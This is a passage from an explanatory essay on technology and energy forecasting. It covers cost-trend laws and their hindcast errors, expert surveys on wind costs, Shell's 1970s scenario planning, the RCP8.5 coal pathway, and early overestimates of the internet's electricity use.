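The exponential forecast did much better, but this test favours it because we chose solar power knowing that it had kept growing. The same method applied to American nuclear power in the early 1970s would have failed badly.

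Extrapolation is also starting to fail for solar power. Extending the 2010–2023 growth rate of 33% a year gives about 2,840 GW of total capacity for 2025, within 2% of the outcome. For 2026 it gives additions of more than 900 GW, against the 547 GW the agency expects. The warning sign was in yearly additions, which grew by just 12% in 2025. Total capacity can only keep growing by 33% a year if additions do too. But the total still grew by 29% in 2025, so someone who watched only that figure would have noticed little wrong.

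The fall in annual additions in 2026 need not be the inflection point of an S-curve. On a logistic curve, additions peak when capacity reaches half its ceiling, so a permanent peak in 2025 would mean that solar capacity levels off at 5,000–6,000 GW. But the agency forecasts about 6,400 GW in 2031. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer were far more optimistic, expecting additions to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW a year during the 2030s.

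A range made in 2019, from constant annual additions to continued exponential growth, would have contained the actual solar capacity in 2025. For 2031, the same method gives a range from about 6,600 GW, if additions stay at their 2025 level, to about 15,600 GW, if capacity grows at its 2010–2023 rate. The agency's forecast is slightly below the bottom of that range.

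## Forecasting technology costs with trend curves and with experts

The range above for solar capacity in 2031, from flat additions to continued exponential growth, has no stated probability. Forecasters of technology costs can state one, because researchers have applied simple trend formulas to decades of prices for dozens of products and measured the typical errors. Other researchers have asked specialists for forecasts and later checked them against actual costs. In the main direct comparison, the formulas were more accurate than the specialists, but both underestimated how far clean energy costs would fall.

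### Two formulas for falling costs

Moore's law, in its general form, makes cost depend only on the date:

cost = *B* × e^(−*at*)

Here *t* is time in years, *a* is the yearly rate of decline and *B* sets the starting level. Wright's law makes cost depend on *x*, the number of units produced so far:

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Theodore Wright proposed this formula for aeroplanes in 1936. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so a *w* of 0.32 means cost falls by 20% per doubling. The usual explanation is that companies learn by doing.

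The choice of law matters for policy. If only time makes solar panels cheaper, a government can do nothing but wait, but under Wright's law it can make prices fall faster by buying more panels. Price records rarely show which law is right, because the two formulas describe the same path, with *w* = *a*/*g*, when cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, credit this explanation to an earlier researcher, Sahal. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost all the records they collected.

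For example, if cumulative production of solar modules grows by 33% a year, it doubles about every 2.4 years. If their cost falls by about 10% a year over the same period, it falls by about 22% per doubling, so a forecaster could use either rate.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops accelerating. When production has been growing 33% a year, cumulative production is about four times the latest year's output. If yearly output then stays level for ten years, cumulative production grows only 3.5-fold. Under Wright's law, costs then fall about 35% over the decade, while under Moore's law they still fall 63%. Solar additions stopped growing in 2026, so this difference may soon matter.

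Wartime production offers a partial test of whether higher demand pushes costs down, as Wright's law implies, because armies order aircraft and tanks whether or not they are getting cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of the Second World War which indicates that it does. But in the same study, a plain exponential trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

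### Testing six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues gathered inflation-adjusted costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They used the data to test how well Moore's law, Wright's law and four alternatives would have predicted past costs.

Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative output, gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law slightly behind at long horizons. A formula based on yearly output did worse at short horizons, which suggests that costs depend on accumulated experience as well as the scale of production. Forecasts from all these formulas were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty.

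Nagy and colleagues tested a formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws, making cost depend on both the date and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the final comparison. Time and production rise together, so the data contain little information about how much each affects cost, and the formula's estimates of their separate effects partly reflect noise. This is an example of overfitting, in which a model with too much freedom matches accidents in the old data and then performs badly on new data.

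Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Choosing the formula carefully therefore helps a forecaster little compared with finding out how erratic the technology's cost has been.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond turned that idea into a formula for the width of a prediction interval. They used Moore's law, which needs only a list of past costs, but changed its treatment of random shocks. With an ordinary fitted trend line, an unusually expensive year is a temporary departure, and the forecast returns to the line. In their version, each year starts from wherever the previous one ended:

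*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, so equal steps in *y* are equal percentage changes in the cost. The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n* is a random shock whose standard deviation, *K*, is the volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

The forecast for *τ* years ahead is the latest cost plus *τ* times the estimated drift. The estimated drift is the total change in *y* over *m* past yearly changes, divided by *m*, so only the first and last costs affect it.

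The forecast can miss because of future shocks. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so their variances add up, and the total after *τ* years is *τK*². It can also miss because past shocks distorted the estimate of the drift. The variance of that estimate is *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the mistake every year, which multiplies the error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*², giving *τ*²*K*²/*m*. Adding the two and dividing by *K*² gives the expected squared error in units of yearly volatility:

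(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The fraction in front is there because the forecaster must also estimate *K*. It equals 2 when *m* is 5 and 1.07 when *m* is 33.

The two terms in the second bracket are equal when *τ* = *m*, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the growth rate is the larger source of error, which is a problem for any young trend, including those in AI. The table gives the typical error for a technology with a volatility of 0.15, the figure for solar modules. A factor of 2 means the outcome is typically half or double the forecast.

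| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 16 past changes | With 33 past changes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made every possible forecast for 53 technologies, using only five past changes at a time. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of up to 20 years. Many of the hindcasts overlap, so they accounted for this by simulating cost histories with the same overlaps.

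The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond matched them by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. This required a carry-over of 0.63, where 0 means none. Direct estimates from the individual cost records averaged only about 0.25, and the tests rejected that value. The 0.63 is therefore partly a correction chosen to make the intervals wide enough, though this single value worked across 20 horizons.

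The errors also shrank as the number of past changes used in the forecasts rose from 4 to 16. This suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable, because older data would have misled the forecasts if the rates had changed often. But faster-improving technologies had more volatile costs, so their forecasts need wider intervals.

### Solar modules ten years ahead

In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 per watt. From 33 past yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 per year and a volatility of 0.15. Over ten years that drift adds up to −1, so the central forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−1), or about $0.30 per watt.

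For the interval, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0, and multiplying by 32/30 gives 13.9. Multiplying the square root of that, 3.7, by the volatility gives a typical error of 0.56 on the logarithmic scale. A 90% interval extends about 1.645 times that far in each direction, a factor of 2.5, so it runs from $0.12 to $0.75. Including the carry-over raises the typical error to 0.73 and widens the interval to between $0.09 and $1.00.

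Although prices had fallen for three decades, the wider version gives about an 8% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2023 than in 2013. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 per watt in 2013 dollars. The central forecast was about 30% too high, which is small relative to the method's own error range. This one outcome can't show whether the interval had the right width, since a price three times as high would also have fallen inside it.

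### The technologies left out of the test

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but kept only those whose costs had clearly fallen. The 13 they excluded include crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, gas-fired power stations, sugar and nuclear electricity. They selected technologies using each one's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The hindcast therefore measures how well trends predict costs for technologies already known to have improved, not how well someone in 1970 would have done without knowing that solar panels would pass this test and reactors would fail it.

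The method does not assume that costs fall. After several years of rising reactor costs, it would have projected further rises, whereas the forecasts cited earlier stayed too low for decades. It is most vulnerable to a reversal, when a technology gets cheaper for ten years and then stops. The selection of technologies removes some of these cases, because a reversal can cancel the earlier decline. Even among the remaining technologies, progress was somewhat slower than predicted at horizons beyond 11 years. Without the selection, the forecasts would probably have looked even more optimistic.

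The sample is also dominated by chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. The chemical data come largely from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil shock raised the price of the raw materials for plastics. Farmer and Lafond found that removing half the technologies at random hardly changed the pattern of errors, but a random half would still be mostly chemicals and metals. The measured errors include the effects of some breaks in trend, but the data mostly miss the break that ruined American energy forecasts.

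### Trend models against experts

Experts could in principle foresee such breaks. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this ability makes their forecasts better. It compared expert elicitations for six energy technologies with forecasts from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, then checked both against actual costs in 2019. The longest forecasts covered ten years.

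The models' 90% intervals contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, the research centre of one of the study's authors. Wide intervals alone could produce that result, but the models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both approaches overestimated costs for five of the six.

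Meng and colleagues think that costs fell faster than expected because government policies and market forces were changing the whole energy sector. If so, the same cause affected several technologies at once, and the six results are equivalent to far fewer than six independent tests. CMCC reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. The comparison covers one group of related technologies in an unusually favourable decade. In a decade of rising interest rates or scarce materials, both approaches could have been too optimistic.

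Experts often give intervals that are too narrow. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combines 16 elicitations in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of five energy technologies, and describes overconfidence as persistent. Experts gave wider ranges in face-to-face interviews than online or by post, and academics and public-sector experts generally gave wider ranges than those in private companies. The width of a reported 90% interval therefore depends partly on who answered and how they were asked.

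Social pressure may explain why experts underestimate large changes. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz in 2021 that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% cost reduction in ten years, even though solar power had achieved one. Formulas aren't subject to this pressure, but they were also too pessimistic in the contest, so social pressure can't explain all of the experts' error.

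One proposed remedy is to have technical specialists work in rounds with people who understand policy, economics and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on these subjects gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Overconfident forecasters should widen their ranges, but only later outcomes can show whether these became wide enough.

### Two surveys of wind experts

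Wind power is a rare case where we can see one profession revise its forecasts. In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 specialists for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. The median forecast was that the cost of wind electricity would fall by 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm.

Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of electricity fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind, according to Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. The experts had expected reductions of roughly this size to take fifteen years. Costs were even lower than in their low-cost case, which was supposed to have only a 10% chance of being too high. This isn't quite a fair test, because the survey asked respondents to ignore interest rates and material prices, and both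 then fell. But Wiser and colleagues estimate that these factors account for only about 5% of the cost of onshore wind electricity.

Respondents also underestimated how fast turbines would grow. They had correctly named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, but 44% to 48% of the growth they forecast for 2014–2030 took place in the first five years. Auctions probably put more pressure on prices than respondents had allowed for.

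Wright's law would have done no better for onshore wind. The cost had fallen by 10–20% per doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 it fell by 35–46% per doubling. For offshore wind, the experts clearly did better than the trend. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would have predicted further increases, while the experts correctly expected costs to fall. Offshore wind is the best case for consulting experts, because they knew about larger turbines and a maturing industry before either affected the cost record.

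The more accurate respondents were more optimistic about costs, which is unsurprising because costs plunged, but they also gave wider ranges. For onshore wind, they tended to understand the whole system rather than one component, and to know several regions.

In a second survey in 2020, 140 experts expected costs to fall by 37–49% by 2050. These percentages were close to those from 2015, but the starting point was much lower, so the predicted costs for 2050 were about half as high as before. Like the International Energy Agency with its solar projections, the experts updated the level and largely kept the old rate of change. That may be right this time, since Wiser and colleagues calculate that the new forecast implies a 13% fall per doubling for onshore wind, in line with the long-term trend. Costs fell exceptionally fast from 2014 to 2019, and extrapolating from those years would have meant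 betting that this pace would continue.

### Asking experts about designs instead of costs

Trend formulas can't help with a technology that has hardly any cost history, such as a new type of geothermal plant. The main alternative is then expert judgement, but experts have performed poorly at forecasting costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way round this problem, developed by Sievert and colleagues in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each needs to be customised for its site or user. These questions concern a design that already exists, and experts can answer them fairly reliably.

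The researchers then matched the experts' ratings to the rates at which costs had fallen for technologies of similar complexity and customisation. When Sievert and colleagues applied the method to solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but these technologies are well known. Experts who rate solar panels today know that they are standardised products, whereas experts in 1975 could only have guessed. A wide range is also more likely to overlap with actual costs.

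The ratings reflect the contrast between solar panels and reactors. Modular technologies, which consist of many small, identical units, tend to get cheaper faster than plants that builders assemble and customise on site. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, the models' cost forecasts for 2030 were lower than the experts' for more modular technologies and higher for less modular ones, so experts may underrate how much modularity affects costs.

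Modularity makes only some aspects of a technology easier to forecast. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars can spread faster than centralised plants because each purchase is small and carries little risk. But their adoption is harder to project because it depends on millions of separate decisions, which are affected by local conditions. A forecaster could be right about the price of solar panels and still badly misjudge how many people will buy them.

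### Two trends inside one price

Wind farms combine factory-made turbines with work on site. Baumgärtner and Farmer separated the costs of the two, using about 20,000 data points on wind and solar power from dozens of countries. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The remaining investment cost, which includes foundations, installation and permits, has not fallen over almost three decades.

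Suppose, for example, that a wind farm costs 100, split equally between turbines and everything else, and that only the turbine cost falls, by 4% a year. The total falls by 2% in the first year. After 25 years the turbines cost 18 and the total is 68, falling by only about 1% a year. A forecaster who extended the original 2% decline would predict 60 after 25 years, which is fairly close, but 36 after 50 years, which is impossible because the other costs are still 50. This floor is obvious from the costs of the parts, but the forecaster could not find it from the early totals alone.

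For wind electricity, Baumgärtner and Farmer put the floor at about $35 per megawatt-hour and forecast a cost of $43 in 2050. They explain the floor by arguing that larger turbines produce cheaper electricity but are harder to install, which cancels out the savings from builders' experience. This is plausible, but the installation costs are very noisy, and the lack of a past trend in them is weaker evidence for a floor than a physical limit would be. A standard way of installing large turbines could lower the floor.

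Solar module costs and the other investment costs of solar power have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Much of that other investment is for work on site, so costs can fall even for work done outside a factory. Standardisation seems to matter more than location. Panels have stayed about the same size, and crews can repeat the same installation many times.

Separating the parts helps only if the forecaster makes good assumptions about how each part's cost falls with experience. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, finds that different reasonable learning structures give very different projections even at the same learning rate. Suppose the world has built ten units of electrolyser capacity, one of them of a new type, and then builds ten more of that type. If the new type's cost depends only on its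 own cumulative production, that production grows elevenfold, and at a learning rate of 20% per doubling the cost falls by 54%. If its cost depends on the cumulative production of all types, that total only doubles and the cost falls by 20%. For a young technology, there may be no data to show which assumption is right.

### Will the declines continue?

More detailed models also give researchers more ways to overfit. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024) examined several recent models, including some that fit S-curves to the spread of solar and wind power. They found cases of overfitting, selective use of data and arbitrary assumptions that made the conclusions unreliable. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves, whose ceilings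 are hard to estimate from early data.

Baumgärtner and Farmer try to avoid the problem by using one simple model for all countries instead of fitting each country separately. They tested it by fitting it to five years of data at a time and predicting how far each country's installation costs would later differ from the world average. These differences shrink over about five to seven years, probably because countries learn from one another. The long-term world trends are harder to test because there are only two of them. The forecast of those trends relies on the earlier hindcasts of other technologies and has the same limits as that sample.

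If the trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, roughly a fifth as much as wind. This excludes the cost of storage for the hours without sunshine. The estimate uses Moore's law, under which costs keep falling whatever happens to production. But Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at recent growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth in production has to slow before then. With Wright's law and a plausible slowdown, their central forecast for solar electricity in 2050 rises to $12–15, up to almost twice as much. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

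## Scenarios at Shell and in climate research

Trend formulas and expert surveys produce a forecast, often with a range around it. Scenario planners instead ask how a plan would fare in several possible futures. An oil company deciding whether to build a refinery might estimate the refinery's profits if demand keeps growing, if demand stalls and if producing countries cut supply. If the refinery loses money in two of the three cases, the managers learn which conditions would make it a bad investment, without having to predict which case will happen.

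The oil company Shell made the scenario method famous in the 1970s. Climate researchers use a version of it to describe future greenhouse gas emissions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) traces such global scenarios to work from the 1970s, including Shell's and *The Limits to Growth*.

### Shell before the oil shock

The best-known account of Shell's scenario work is *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). Pierre Wack, a French economist, ran that work from 1971 to 1981. Since 1965 the company had planned six years ahead, using a system that assumed existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies suggested that they couldn't, because demand for Middle Eastern oil was on course to exceed what the producing countries would want to sell.

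The team's first scenarios, in 1971, combined obvious uncertainties such as economic growth and the taxes that producing countries would charge. Managers found these scenarios reasonable but useless, because a list of possible outcomes gave them no basis for a decision. Wack then tried to separate real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", which are the consequences of events that have already happened. For example, after heavy rain on the upper Ganges, anyone can predict a flood downstream a few days later.

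The team looked for such elements in the oil market by comparing each exporting country's reserves with its ability to spend oil income. Oil companies wanted Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but the country would have earned far more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Wack concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and a strong motive to pump them quickly.

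In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. In three of them, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, when producers were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The other three assumed there would be enough energy, and the team included them mainly to show managers how much would have to go right. One of these, nicknamed "three miracles", required huge oil discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to pump whatever customers wanted, and no war or accident in a market without spare capacity. In 1973 the team dropped the scenarios that assumed enough energy and treated a disruption as certain, leaving open its timing, its size and how governments would respond.

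The Arab oil embargo began that October. The scenarios included the right kind of event but dated it about two years too late and badly underestimated its size. The highest price in Shell's January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel, according to Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, recalls privately predicting $10–12 and says the actual rise was in line with that. He also quotes a May 1973 report in which Shell's planners called their crisis scenario "an extreme assumption", which fits poorly with Wack's later statement that they knew a disruption would happen.

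### Did the scenarios help Shell?

Wack says the team warned exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions and told refiners they would soon be in a low-growth industry. Shell also warned governments and gave its national companies more freedom to respond. But Wack admits that after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The embargo persuaded many of the rest.

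In an anniversary book, Shell (2013) claims that the 1973 scenarios brought billions of dollars in gains because the company sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. To check this, an outsider would need to know what Shell would have done without the scenarios and how its competitors fared.

Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), two insiders sympathetic to Shell's scenario work, report in *Living in the Futures* that they interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team and found no solid examples of Shell anticipating events better than other companies. They still think scenarios made managers more open to surprises. Their finding carries some weight because they had every reason to say that Shell did anticipate events better.

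Historians have had trouble checking the story independently. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, notes that it comes mostly from Shell insiders and commissioned historians, and that insiders organised the only public archive. Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios directly improved strategy or profits. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, is less sceptical and finds evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced the company, and in government archives that they influenced Britain's response to the crisis.

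However, a scenario can influence a company's decisions without benefiting the company. Jefferson links a 1971 scenario with more coal and nuclear power to Shell's costly purchase in 1973 of half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor company. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that it couldn't build the reactor profitably.

BP also foresaw, in a 1967 study, that producing countries might restrict supply, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), and Turnbull reports that other oil companies warned governments too. The historian Madureira nevertheless credits Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and the American official James Akins with guessing what was ahead. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Wack's team understood the oil producers, but poor evidence that this made Shell richer.

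One success is also weak evidence for the method, since Shell had completed 34 rounds of scenarios and updates by 2013. In January 1976 its planners expected nuclear power to approach 50% of electricity generation by 1990, but its worldwide share never came close. A year later they correctly expected solar panels to become much cheaper but to have no major impact before the first decades of the 21st century.

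### A climate pathway built on coal

Warming by 2100 depends partly on how much fossil fuel people burn, so climate researchers run their models on several emissions pathways. RCP8.5, published in 2011, is the highest of four. The 8.5 is the extra heat, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, that human activity would be trapping by 2100 on this pathway.

According to Pielke's *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, the designers first chose the four heating levels, then asked economic modellers how the world might reach them. Reaching 8.5 meant assuming a large increase in energy from coal, which Pielke, a long-standing critic of the pathway, puts at about eightfold.

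In the 1990s, coal reserves looked sufficient for 300 years or more at the rate of use at the time. *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016) explains that energy modellers therefore treated coal as a virtually unlimited backstop that would replace oil and gas after 2050 unless governments intervened.

But if coal use grows eightfold over a century at a steady rate, the total burned equals about 340 years of use at the starting rate, so coal use on this pathway would exhaust the supply by 2100. The statistic was also out of date by 2016, because annual consumption of hard coal had doubled since 1990.

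Ritchie found a more basic problem, according to BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017). The estimates covered all the coal that geologists had identified, including coal that companies might never be able to recover. The coal modellers treated resources as reserves, which is the opposite of Hubbert's mistake.

At first, emissions seemed to follow RCP8.5. In 2020 Christopher Schwalm and colleagues calculated that cumulative carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters replied that this result depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions had already fallen below the pathway. World coal use has grown only slightly since the early 2010s, and by 2025 fossil emissions were about 38 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 46 billion in RCP8.5. As with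 solar capacity, the cumulative total gave little warning of this gap.

### Was RCP8.5 ever presented as likely?

Defenders of RCP8.5 point out that its designers did not assign it a probability and placed it at the top of the range. High emissions are useful in a climate model because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation. A physicist can use the scenario to study how ice sheets respond to extreme heat without believing that the world will burn as much coal as it assumes.

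However, the modellers who built RCP8.5 also called it a business-as-usual case, and many later studies used it to show what would happen without climate policy. Readers will reasonably take "business as usual" to mean "likely unless we act". In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017), Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded that such high-coal futures were exceptionally unlikely and that RCP8.5 should not be a research priority. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), Pielke and Ritchie blamed its continued use on a failure of scientific self-correction.

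The energy analyst Michael Liebreich goes further, writing in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* that by 2017 nobody could justify using RCP8.5 for any purpose. His claim is too strong for the ice-sheet study, but it is fair for a study that presents damage under RCP8.5 as the expected result of inaction.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate-model experiments, now call emissions this high implausible. They cite cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. Pielke replies that the pathway was implausible from the start. This disagreement affects how we should score the scenario. If policy prevented the coal boom, the "no policy" condition wasn't met, so the scenario went untested. If the coal was never recoverable at a reasonable cost, the scenario was wrong even for a world without climate policy. The reserve figures support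 Pielke on coal, but they don't show how high emissions would have been without climate policy, which also helped make solar power cheap.

### The case for and against probabilities

Wack and Newland knew that American scenario writers assigned probabilities, but deliberately chose not to. They wanted managers to consider whether a future was plausible and what they would do in it, instead of dismissing it as unlikely. Probabilities can also give a false sense of precision. In January 1971, Shell published a probabilistic forecast of what producing countries would charge for oil, and Jefferson says the forecasters apparently could not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975.

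Climate researchers had the same argument in 2001. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, complained that the IPCC's emissions scenarios came without probabilities, which left policymakers to guess them even though the experts who wrote the scenarios could guess better. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, two of those experts, replied that nobody can rerun social history like a laboratory experiment to measure how often each outcome occurs.

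The probabilities of scenarios can only be judgements, but readers make these judgements even when none are given. When Shell offered three scenarios, managers tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 the team usually offered two. Wack himself judged the disruption scenarios the most likely and the "three miracles" scenario clearly impossible. He also wrote that decision makers "have a right to know just how uncertain they are".

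Readers of a large collection of scenarios may similarly be tempted to treat the share of scenarios with some outcome as the probability of that outcome. Wagenvoort compared the scenarios in the IPCC's latest assessment with a statistical forecast based on 120 past cases of growth, mostly in the use of technologies. The collection over-represented scenarios with low solar growth, while many of its scenarios had more wind power than the forecast. The median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 was about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours, with a 90% prediction interval from 13 to 470 trillion. The top of that range is 36 times the bottom, so a forecast with probabilities can still show deep uncertainty.

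### Why detail makes a story convincing

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who both study energy and climate policy, argued that detailed storylines mislead people about probability. A vivid chain of causes makes an outcome easier to imagine, so it feels more likely, even though each added detail makes the storyline less likely to come true. The storyline also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same outcome.

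Suppose a planner in 1972 gives a 60% chance of an oil supply disruption by 1980. If one occurs, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that exporting countries will cause it deliberately, and if they do, a 40% chance that it will come in 1975. The probability that exporting countries will deliberately cause a disruption in 1975 is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%, which is a fifth of the probability of any disruption by 1980. The more detailed story still sounds more convincing because it has a culprit and a date.

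Wack used the same arithmetic to discredit "three miracles". Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. For three independent regions, the chance that all three would succeed is 2.7%. If success in one region made success in the others more likely, the chance would be higher, but at most 30%.

Large computer models have a similar problem. In *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with several independent inputs, each equally likely to be low, central or high. With ten inputs, the chance that all take their central value is about 1 in 59,000, so the "central scenario" represents very few of the possible futures. With 15 inputs that follow bell curves, at least one has an even chance of being more than two standard deviations from its average. They acknowledge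 that real inputs are often related, which weakens the effect.

Elder and colleagues conclude that modellers should use these models to explain how an energy system works instead of projecting its future. For example, a modeller might find that a policy protecting investors from risk leads to 20–50% more wind power in the model. Elder and colleagues would report the mechanism, that lower risk reduces interest rates and makes wind farms cheaper to finance, instead of presenting the increase as a prediction. They would then try to disprove the mechanism with other models and evidence.

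This is good advice, but a utility still needs a number to decide how many power stations to order, and a mechanism alone doesn't supply one. Explanations can also be wrong, and comparing projections with outcomes helps expose this, as it did with the International Energy Agency's view of solar power.

### When a scenario holds up

A scenario's writers can claim success too easily if any resemblance to later events counts. A fair test depends on the scenario's purpose. If a set of scenarios was meant to cover the range of futures to prepare for, the outcome should fall inside that range. Shell's January 1973 set fails this test on price, because even its most extreme case was far too low.

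If a scenario rests on a causal claim, that claim should hold even if the scenario gets the date wrong. Wack's team expected oil exporters to restrict supply because they couldn't usefully spend more income. The 1973 embargo is weak support for this reasoning, because its immediate cause was a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. But prices stayed high after the embargo ended, which fits the team's reasoning better.

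A scenario can also help with a decision even if it doesn't come true. Wack's team wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. If preparing early costs little and being caught unprepared costs a lot, preparing is sensible even when the disruption is fairly unlikely. Such scenarios should then be judged by whether the team estimated those costs correctly.

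To evaluate a conditional pathway such as RCP8.5, researchers need to check first whether the condition held, and then whether the predicted result followed. It helps to name measurable quantities and dates in advance. *AI 2027* could be graded because it did this. RCP8.5 had published figures for every decade, but researchers had not agreed how far emissions or coal use could fall below those figures before they should stop treating the pathway as business as usual.

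## Forecasts of the electricity used by computers and data centres

In May 1999, the American writers Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that computers would soon require much more coal. They wrote that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that digital technology could use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. The 8% estimate was about eight times too high. Forecasts of rapid growth continued to be too high for years, and many people learned to discount them. Then companies began filling data centres with AI servers, and electricity use grew faster than the forecasts of slow growth had predicted.

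### Half the grid for the internet

Huber and Mills's article, reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), assumed that a PC and its accessories draw 1,000 watts and that the average user is online for 12 hours a week. It concluded that each PC uses about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although 12 hours a week at that power comes to only 624. Adding servers, routers and other network equipment brought the total to 290 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 290 billion kilowatt-hours, a year. This was 8% of US electricity, and including computers that were not online raised the share to 13%.

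Huber and Mills's forecast conflicts with another number in the same article. They put the growth of total electricity use at about 3% a year, or 34% over ten years. For digital equipment to go from 13% of the total to half of that larger total, all other uses would have to shrink by 23%. If other uses stayed level, the total would have to grow by 5.7% a year.

Mills published the details in a report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. That connection was a good reason to check the numbers. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, checked them in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (1999).

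| Equipment | Mills (TWh) | Corrected (TWh) | Main correction |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Large computers at internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | Each uses about 19 kilowatts with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted websites as servers |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | New estimate based on minutes of calls |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts each, not 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 watts each, for 7 hours a week, not 12 |
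| Routers | 24 | 5.2 | Typical models use far less than the largest |
| Manufacturing | 29 | 6.0 | A fifth as much electricity per PC |
| *Total* | *295* | *36* | |

Koomey and colleagues cut an estimate of the electricity used by web servers by a factor of 25 by correcting two fivefold errors. One server can host many websites, so they assumed an average of five, and they also cut the power per server to a fifth. Another common source of error was using the maximum power that manufacturers print on a device. Devices typically draw only a third to a half of that in use.

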